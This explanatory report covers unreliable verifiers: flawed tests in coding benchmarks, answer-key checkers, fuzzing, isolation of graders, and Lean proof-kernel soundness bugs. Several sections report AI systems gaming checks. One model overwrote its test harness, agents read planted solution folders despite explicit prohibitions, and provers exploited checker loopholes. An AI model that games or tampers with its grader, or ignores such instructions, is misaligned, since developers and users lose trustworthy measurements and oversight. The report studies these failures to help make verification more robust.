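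Model-written tests can also reject correct work. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some failed because of a wrong file path, and at least one required the opposite of the function's documented behaviour. Rajan also cites a study in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

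Running each new test on the reference fix first removes many of these faults, but a test that accepts the reference fix can still accept the wrong patch it was meant to block. Rajan asked an AI judge which tests would work. Execution could check 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked the wrong patch, and 31 of them were correct. In one configuration, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

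Running every test on both the correct and the wrong patch gave better results. Rajan later used this method to get working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each of these tests rejects one known mistake, but it may also reject correct fixes that differ from the one it was checked against.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) shows that many tests can be flawed even after human screening. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so at least 16% had this flaw even if every task outside the review was sound.

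OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on the benchmark's problems and solutions. A model that has memorized the original fix can match details that the tests require but the task never mentions, so it may pass where a model that solves the problem from scratch fails.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks included requirements written by people. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company audited this benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The maintainers then spent 404 engineer hours repairing or removing 480 tasks. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, 23 still accepted a wrong patch.

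Training collections get less scrutiny than benchmarks. Their builders usually confirm only that the original code fails the tests and the reference fix passes them. Zhang and colleagues used two AI models to examine individual checks in SWE-Gym's tests. When either model suspected that a check was too narrow, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report and ran the tests on it. By this method, they found that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix.

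About half of these tasks tested behaviour the report never requested. Others required an unstated function name, exact wording or an arbitrary design choice. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 suspected checks without seeing the verdicts, and agreed in 33 cases that neither the report nor the code settled what the check required. The true rate may therefore be somewhat below 55%.

Flawed tasks are easy to mistake for hard ones. In a training set drawn from SWE-Gym, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one case, adding a single sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the model from zero to seven successes in eight attempts.

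Many developers drop tasks that the model never solves, which saves computing time but doesn't remove the errors that do the most harm to training. A task that the model always fails gives no training signal, so a flawed test affects learning only when some attempts pass and others fail. One task was to add a warning, but the bug report didn't give its wording, and the hidden test accepted only the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because of the wording, so training rewarded guessing or remembering it.

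Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on several sets of 512 tasks and compared the results. The audited set had nearly the same difficulty as the original.

| Training tasks in Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, held-out tasks | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
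| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audit raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original tasks, while replacing the never-solved tasks gave no overall benefit. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the individual runs overlap on each benchmark. The experiment can't separate the effect of removing bad tests from the effect of replacing impossible tasks with solvable ones.

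### Answer keys and fuzzing

Programs that compare answers with a key also tend to reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, usually written in a different language, format or notation from the key.

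A checker's minor settings can matter as much as the choice of software. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in other ways. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true answer was 10,000 or more. A permitted error of one part in 10,000, which is harmless for small numbers, would have this effect.

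Developers can look for such mistakes before training by fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many altered answers whose correctness they already know. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested verifiers that contained planted faults. A mathematics checker that accepted the first number anywhere in a response approved 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing the numbers strictly cut it to zero. A code checker that also accepted printed text as proof of success had a false-positive rate of 55%. Requiring the function to return the right value cut this to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

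Ray also tried existing software on 60 wrong answers and 40 correct ones. One open-source checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of the wrong answers because they contained the right number, even though they didn't present it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the wrong answers and, in this trial, all 40 correct ones, but it could parse only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. With more varied formats, a checker that can parse fewer responses would probably reject more correct work.

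A separate validator for structured commands failed to parse any of 80 wrong inputs, so it accepted none of them. The trial therefore did not test whether the validator could recognise a wrong command. Developers need to count how many inputs a verifier can parse as well as how many it accepts.

Fuzzing can find only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to generate. Ray planted the main faults, defined the correct verdicts and trained no language model, so the zeros apply only to those cases. A verifier that passes before training can also do worse as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

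### Graders that the tested system can reach

A thorough test suite provides little protection if the system being tested can change the result. In Countdown-Code, an environment that Khalifa and colleagues built in 2026, a model can overwrite its own test harness. The study in the previous section that first trained models on a few examples of reward hacking used this environment. Gupta and Joshi report that hacking peaked at 80 to 90% of responses. In another experiment in their survey, a small model called Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of responses and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

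Finished models also exploit such access without training on the task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text games, so that software could record exactly when a model used one. Twelve models cheated in 17.2% of runs on average. They exploited a bug in a game's code in 34.8% of runs where one was available, but edited the opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. Models generally cheated more in harder games. When they played ten games in a row, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

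In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic computing tasks. They put a folder containing the reference solution and the tests in the agent's workspace, and varied only the part of the prompt about that folder.

| Agent's model in Roth and colleagues | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told there may be an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
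|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The figures without a warning are open to dispute because a note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid the agent to open them. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The columns with explicit prohibitions are clearer evidence of disobedience. The figures also leave out any cheating that didn't involve the planted folder.

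Cheating rates on one test do not carry over to another. In ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by violating the description. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on it, all but Gemini, and each cheated on 78 to 100% of the tasks. The same four models cheated at most 2% of the time on another benchmark, EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted-folder tasks but least often on ImpossibleBench.

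Cheating can make a measurement of ability almost meaningless. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length is called the model's time horizon. In June 2026 METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust. METR later investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer key.

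Instructions reduced cheating in most of these experiments, but the most effective ones told the agent exactly what to leave alone. A developer who knew about an exposed answer file could remove it instead. Developers can give only a general warning about weaknesses they don't know of, and the agents in the table still cheated on 12 to 60% of tasks after receiving one.

Isolating the grader is a more dependable remedy. The tests and answers stay outside the system's workspace, and the harness runs the submitted work where that work cannot read them or alter the recorded result. This would have blocked the planted folder and the overwriting in Countdown-Code. Rajan cites a project that combined isolation with repeated attack and repair and reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. Rajan also attacked 62 tasks from a later version, making one attempt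 at each, and only one attempt to interfere with the harness succeeded. It was aimed at a proof checker.

Even a well-isolated grader can fail to check the answer properly. On a set of scientific tasks, Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task to find a shortcut without reading the tests or tampering with the grading, and it passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference answers in known ways, such as by rescaling them or adding noise, and submitted them to 40 of the graders. Five accepted answers that were clearly wrong. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to an answer in which Rajan had replaced the requested locations with "not a number".

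## What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof covers every case its statement mentions, but the person who relies on it sees only a verdict produced by software. In Lean, the language of the proofs that came with OpenAI's October manuscripts, the software around the kernel has produced false verdicts, and in 2026 the kernel itself did too.

### From a statement to a verdict

Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025) introduces Lean with a theorem that says 2 is equal to 2. With its proof filled in, the theorem takes two lines:

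```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and statement. The word "by" introduces a proof script, which is a list of tactics. Each tactic is a small program that builds part of a proof. The only tactic here is rfl, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

Lean first elaborates these lines, filling in whatever the author left out. Here the author did not specify the kind of number, so Lean defaults to the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). It then runs the tactic, which produces a proof term, a complete proof in Lean's underlying logic. This one is a few symbols long and amounts to "use the rule that a = a, with 2 for a".

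The kernel receives the elaborated statement and the proof term, but not the script. In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, or category of expressions, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel computes the proof term's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. Here both are 2 = 2, so the kernel adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems it has accepted. The editor then shows two blue check marks beside the theorem.

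The comparison can involve calculation. The same script proves 1 + 1 = 2, because the kernel evaluates 1 + 1 and gets 2. The kernel would reject the same proof term for 2 = 3, because no calculation turns 2 into 3. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* that the kernel's equality test is incomplete, meaning it sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. The kernel then rejects a valid proof, which makes some extra work for the author but does not cause the kernel to accept a false theorem.

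A buggy tactic or a script that an AI system wrote by guesswork cannot make a false theorem pass. As with proof-carrying code, the recipient has to trust the checker but not the source of the proof.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof term proves the formal statement, given the definitions, theorems and axioms already in the environment. The theorem's name doesn't affect the verdict, so the kernel would have accepted the same two lines if the author had called the theorem riemann_hypothesis.

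### What the verdict depends on

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms, which *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference describes as standard and benign. One of them makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Any file can declare more axioms, including the very theorem it is supposed to prove. A one-line proof can then cite that axiom, and the kernel will accept the proof.

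The axioms and rules must also be consistent, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding certain very large infinite sets. That proof does not directly cover some features added in Lean 4.

Kang and Kim explain why, for many safety claims, the theory only needs to be consistent. Suppose a theory proves that no input makes a program fail, but one input does. Running the program on that input is a finite calculation, and any theory with enough arithmetic can prove its result. The theory would then prove both that no input causes a failure and that this one does, so it would be inconsistent.

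Most proofs also cite theorems from imported files. The user has to trust that whoever wrote those files checked their proofs and declared no false axioms. Lean lets a file add notation and run programs while Lean builds it, so a malicious file could change how Lean reads a later statement or damage the user's computer.

The kernel is itself a compiled program, so it depends on a working compiler, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, memory management and a processor. A harness must also call Lean correctly and record the result. Repeating the check on another computer would probably expose a random hardware fault, but not a bug in software that both computers run.

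### Failures outside the kernel

Lean marks a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and normally warns the user about it. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean's interface could hide such a gap by suppressing the warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the bug involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that would finish the proof. The tactic could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the usual kernel check.

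The bug affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model that writes Lean proofs. One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems, and two were for PutnamBench, which uses problems from a university mathematics competition. No finished proof had reached the kernel, so it had not accepted anything false.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence that this model had learned to exploit a loophole, since `apply?` is also a normal tool for finding proofs.

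In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepted that anyone who listed the axioms behind these theorems, or tried to use the theorems in another proof, would have noticed the problem. Kevin Buzzard added that the trick could not have entered Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Mathlib's automatic checks reject any file in which a tactic produces a message, as `apply?` does.

Proofs that rely on the compiler carry a different risk. Some calculations are too slow for the kernel, so the tactic `native_decide` compiles them to machine code, runs them and has the kernel accept the result as an axiom. The proof then also depends on the compiler and on every fast routine that a library substitutes for a logical definition. If a routine disagrees with the definition it replaces, the axiom can be false.

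According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, errors of this kind have produced proofs of False, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. Carneiro calls the general feature "unsound by design" and left it out of Lean4Lean, his checker for Lean proofs. The Lean Language Reference, however, describes tactics that use compiled code only for a specific purpose as generally trustworthy, because the additional code is fixed and people have vetted it.

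In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the flaw behind this affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and that the company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel. The release notes for the next version, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, list a fix for a mismatch between that function's logical definition and its runtime behaviour.

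### Checks for untrusted proofs

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Lean's blue check marks are enough for honest proofs in everyday work, but other proofs need stronger checks.

| Check | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom listing | Reveals gaps, added axioms and compiled calculations, including those in earlier theorems | Dishonest imported files, and bugs in the listing command |
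| Replay with lean4checker | Passes the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that a program inserted without a check | Corrupted files, and harmful code that runs during the build |
| SafeVerify | Replays the proofs, compares the statements with a target file and allows only the three standard axioms | Corrupted files and kernel errors |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation, then replays it and compares its statement with a trusted one | Errors in the kernel, the isolation, Comparator itself or the trusted statement |
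| Comparator with a second kernel | Requires two kernels to accept the proof | Errors that get past both kernels, and the other weaknesses of Comparator |

According to Rute, replay did not catch the DeepSeek example. This is probably because the faulty proof left no stored theorem for the kernel to reject. In May 2025, Rute proposed a checker that would start from a list of required theorems and compare each submitted proof with a trusted version of its statement. He also wanted it to avoid Lean's axiom-listing command, which is part of the user interface and may have bugs.

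Comparator follows a similar plan. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file and chooses which axioms to allow. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, where the submission's code cannot reach the checker, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it validates the format, checks the proof with the kernel and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists an option to add nanoda, an independently written kernel.

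Comparator's documented procedure requires an exported proof that the kernel accepts. This suggests that Comparator does address the `apply?` bug, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it does not.

Compiled calculations are incompatible with this arrangement, because external checkers do not have access to Lean's compiler. Allowing these calculations requires permitting extra axioms, which can create a new weakness. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a commercial proof checker, explains that since Lean 4.29 the names of these axioms have depended on the theorem. A filter can allow them by a name pattern, but an adversary could give a false axiom a matching name, so Axiom Math advises against such patterns for untrusted code.

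### Soundness bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug in a kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers fixed several in the summer of 2026, and AI systems had helped find many of them.

The first came from Patrick Hulin, who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted, and Comparator users were not at risk.

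The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

Kumar's proof had no marked gaps, but it relied on a missing check in the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers submitted a fix within an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that the bug worked even against Comparator.

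The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did not have the same bug but had an unrelated one that users could fix by updating. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report about nanoda.

Developers then examined the kernel more closely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists 12 changes, five of which fixed soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used Comparator without a second kernel.

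Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False in Lean, and reported them. The fixes first appeared in version 4.33.1 in August (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*) and again in version 4.34.0 in September.

| Kind of error | First fixed in | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on variables in a definition (Hulin) | 4.32.1 | Not reported |
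| Missing type check in nested data types (Kumar) | 4.32.2 | Did not share the bug, but an older version had another one |
| Stored results made an equality test depend on earlier tests (Selsam) | 4.33.1 | Rejected both known exploits |
| Malformed expression passed a test that should have rejected it (Selsam) | 4.33.1 | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory corruption after a counter overflowed (Selsam) | 4.33.1 | Unaffected |

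The error with stored results arose from the incomplete equality test described above. The kernel could confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. It stored successful comparisons and combined them to save time, so its result for A and C could depend on what it had compared before. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different exploits.

The release notes list no genuine published theorem that depended on these bugs. Only deliberately constructed input triggers the three that Selsam reported, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people checking their own code. According to Kang and Kim, the Lean files for OpenAI's October manuscripts use a version released after the fixes. The DeepSeek proofs are therefore the only published results known to have been affected by a checking failure, and the interface caused that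 failure.

Future false proofs may be harder to notice than Kumar's. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* reports that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could see that it was a cheat, and so could Anthropic's Claude. Its author predicts that within a year a false proof will survive review by both people and AI systems. A routine lemma among thousands of machine-written ones may get none of the scrutiny that a famous open problem attracts.

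### Small kernels and second opinions

A small kernel is easier to inspect, test and rewrite from scratch. Lean's history gives some support for keeping the kernel small. Carneiro says that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers made the kernel faster by adding direct arithmetic on large numbers, nested data types and a shortcut for extracting parts of a data structure.

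All three additions contributed to the problems of 2026. Kumar's proof exploited nested data types, and one of Selsam's bugs involved the shortcut. The developers also had to require a newer version of the arithmetic library, because errors in older versions could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean 3's kernel did not need code for nested data types, because Lean 3 translated them into simpler ones before they reached the kernel.

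The comparison is not entirely fair to Lean 4, because AI systems as capable as those of 2026 never searched Lean 3 for soundness bugs. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had such bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges in its discussion of the Collatz proof.

A second kernel helps because a false proof has to get past both programs. When one accepts a proof and the other rejects it, developers learn that at least one has a bug. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels and a website, the Lean Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit another. The arena's *Checker "kiota"* shows that a kernel written in Rust checked all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. The same kernel did not accept the test navier-stokes-euler, although it was expected to. A user who requires kernels to agree therefore has to deal with more correct proofs that fail the check.

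A second kernel adds more protection the more its implementation differs from the first. Lean4Lean shared the bug behind the Collatz proof because its code for nested data types is a translation of the official kernel's code. Nanoda shared one of Selsam's bugs, even though it is a separate program. It did not have the memory bug because it does not use Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for running Lean programs.

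Another approach is to prove that the kernel is correct. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a kernel for Lean, in Lean so that he could prove theorems about its code. It is fast enough for practical use. It checked Mathlib and its dependencies in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel. He has proved that its main functions, which infer types, simplify expressions and compare them, do what Lean's logic requires.

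While attempting the proof, Carneiro found a bug that testing had missed. One function relied on a number stored in a small, fixed amount of memory. He could not prove the function correct because the number could overflow. When it did, the software continued with a value of zero, which could lead the official kernel to accept a contradiction. The developers fixed the bug after he reported it.

The verification does not yet cover nested and other inductive data types, the shortcut for extracting parts of a structure, or the step that adds a new theorem to the environment. Kumar's proof and one of Selsam's bugs relied on features in these areas.

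Even a complete verification would show only that the kernel follows Lean's rules. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove that those rules are consistent unless they are inconsistent. A stronger theory could prove their consistency, but then someone would have to trust that theory.

### Where verified software fails

Formally verified software has a similar boundary between the verified code and everything it relies on. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, looking for bugs on both sides of that boundary. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to cooperate even when messages go missing or one of them crashes.

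Researchers found 16 bugs in verified distributed systems. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, although protocol bugs are common in unverified distributed systems.

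In a more recent example, ten AI agents used Lean to write and verify lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a test that fed the program large numbers of altered inputs. The test found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime and another flaw in an unverified part of the program.

The proofs seem to have worked in both cases, although finding no bugs in the verified code does not show that it has none. A protocol's proof is also only as reliable as the tools that checked it, and two of the 16 bugs were in those tools.

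### A proof about a model

Decades earlier, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had raised related objections to program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, simplified it and used the theorem in their own work. They expected that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and tedious.

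A shared kernel addresses part of this objection because people can examine the one program that checks all the proofs instead of reading each proof. Many users have a reason to do so, as Lean has more than 250,000 installations. But the bugs of 2026 remained in a kernel that many people relied on, so wide use does not mean that people have examined it closely. A verdict also does not provide the understanding that mathematicians gain by reading and discussing a proof.

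*Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988) argues that no proof can guarantee what will happen when someone runs a program. On this view, a proof can establish how the program behaves on an abstract machine, because axioms define what that machine does. But a real computer is a physical object, and only observation can show whether it behaves as the axioms describe.

Fetzer's premise is right, but proofs about programs are still useful. A proof establishes that the program will meet its specification if the hardware, the operating system and the other software behave as the model assumes. If the proof is sound and the program still fails to meet its specification, at least one of those assumptions must be false, so engineers can concentrate their tests on the assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code that could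 automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Kang and Kim explain why the match between model and machine matters more in security than in mathematics. Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a proof that a program is secure depends on how the deployed system behaves, and an attacker will look for places where the system departs from the model. Testing can reduce that gap, but neither better hardware nor a flawless kernel would have fixed the three bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the specifications.

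## When a specification says something other than what was meant

If a specification differs from what its author wanted, a sound proof kernel and a working test harness will still accept the wrong thing. No proof checker tests faithfulness, which is the agreement between a formal specification and the requirement it is supposed to express.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a person who asks for a program that sorts a list. In Dafny, the specification could look like this:

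```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The program takes a list of whole numbers, a, and returns another list, b. The word "ensures" introduces a postcondition, a condition the output must meet. |b| is the length of b, and the postcondition is that no item in b is larger than any item after it.

The following program meets that specification:

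```
{ b := []; }
```

A sorting method that ignores its input and returns an empty list can pass verification in Dafny if the specification requires only that no two items of the output be out of order. The method turns 3, 1, 2 into an empty list, but an empty list has no pairs of items, so the proof is valid for every input. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

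Some obvious repairs are not enough. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program can return 0, 0, 0. If the two lists must also contain the same values, a program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The specification has to count copies, which Dafny can do by comparing multisets, collections in which the number of copies matters but the order does not:

```
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
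  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

For the input 3, 1, 3, only 1, 3, 3 meets both conditions. Every other input also has exactly one acceptable output.

A specification can also require too much. If a sorting specification uses < instead of <=, no program can satisfy it on the input 3, 1, 3, because two equal numbers can't be in strictly increasing order. Verification then fails even for a program that sorts correctly, and somebody will probably look for the reason. A specification that requires too little causes no such failure, because correct programs satisfy it too.

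Many specifications also have a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle. If no input meets the precondition, every program satisfies the specification.

### Common faults in formal statements

Formal theorem statements have similar problems. Many such statements come from autoformalization, in which an AI system translates an informal statement into a formal one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who described the hidden gaps in DeepSeek's proofs, also audited the statements in five Lean benchmarks, and the examples below come from that audit.

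| Fault | What the author meant | What the formal version does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 997 different points have at least 1,991 different midpoints | Allows the points to coincide | False, because 997 copies of one point have only one midpoint |
| Dropped part | Prove an inequality about triangles and find when equality holds | Asks only for the inequality | Easier than the original problem |
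| Wrong domain | The smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5 | Divides whole numbers and discards the remainder | False, because the smallest is now 9 |
| Contradictory assumptions | N is the shortest period of a repeating word | Assumes that no number below N is a period, not even 0 | Any conclusion follows |
| Arithmetic convention | Every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5 | Uses subtraction that stops at 0 | False, because 2 has only the first form |

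An omission can make a theorem easier or harder to prove, depending on where it occurs. If the theorem leaves out the assumption that the points differ, it is stronger than its author intended, and false. Leaving out the question about equality makes it weaker, so a prover can get full credit for solving only half of the problem.

The contradictory assumptions come from an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. A word such as "ababab…" repeats every two letters, so its shortest period is 2. But shifting any word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so 0 also counts as a period under Lean's definition. The theorem assumes that no number below N is a period, which is therefore false for every word. This makes the theorem vacuous, meaning it is trivially true and establishes nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives the theorem from this contradiction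 without solving any of the problem. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

The arithmetic conventions exist because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves a result undefined, the library assigns one, so 2 / 0 = 0 and the square root of −1 is 0. Subtracting natural numbers has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. These choices don't make Lean inconsistent, but a familiar-looking formula can mean something different from what it means in ordinary mathematics.

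In the last example in the table, a and b are positive whole numbers. For b = 1 to 5, ordinary arithmetic gives b² − 4b + 5 the values 2, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Lean works out b² − 4b first and gets 0 for every b up to 4, so the values become 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10. The number 2, which equals 1² + 1, is missing from the second list, so the formal version of the claim is false, even though the original is true and contains the same symbols.

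Sometimes the informal problem is itself wrong, and a faithful translation would preserve the mistake. A problem in ProverBench gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but with two variables swapped. One of its supposed solutions is x = 2, y = 5, for which the left side is 28 and the right side is 40.

### What the audit counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for these faults automatically. When a statement contains a division, for example, the checker tries to prove from the statement's assumptions that the divisor isn't zero, and reports the division if it can't. The checkers produced 4,833 findings on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Of these findings, 398 were mechanically certified, for example by a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions conflict.

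These numbers can't be read as error rates, because many of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of the same benchmark, so one fault can count several times, and one statement can trigger several checkers. An uncertified finding may also be harmless, because the checker may have missed an assumption that rules out the problem. The researchers examined 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 13 were false alarms. Half of the certified findings, 199, are axioms declared in ProverBench's files, and 79 are counterexamples.

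The checkers also miss many faults because they examine only the formal statement, so they cannot detect that a question about equality is missing. In one version of ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate problems, they certified only five faults. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) used labels from a separate audit that compared ProofNet's statements with their informal sources and marked 204 of the 367 labelled statements incorrect. The two groups may have used different versions of ProofNet, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

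Faulty statements can lower a prover's score by making problems impossible to prove, or raise it by being weaker than the originals. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. When they tested provers on a version of ProofNet with the weaker statements repaired, pass rates fell.

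Impossible problems lower a prover's score and overly easy ones raise it, so the two effects can cancel. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound problems, 10 impossible ones and 10 that are far too easy. A prover that solves 40 of the sound problems and all the easy ones scores 50%, the same as its rate on the sound problems alone, even though a fifth of the benchmark doesn't measure its ability.

### False statements that survived AI review

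AI systems can review formal statements as well as write them, but they do not reliably find the faults. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalized a large part of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model fitted to some data will predict new data. People planned the proofs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the details. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced about 30,000 lines of Lean.

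Three of the formal statements were false, although the AI system had reviewed them several times. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve. This works if the rectangle is as tall as the curve's highest point, but the curve could rise and fall. For example, the curve x(1 − x) has height 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so a rectangle with the height of either end has no area, but the area under the curve between them is 1/6.

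The agent never proved any of the three statements. It kept reporting unfinished proofs and proposed increasingly drastic changes to them, until a person constructed counterexamples. The researchers now recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and suspect the statement when its proof stays unfinished for a long time.

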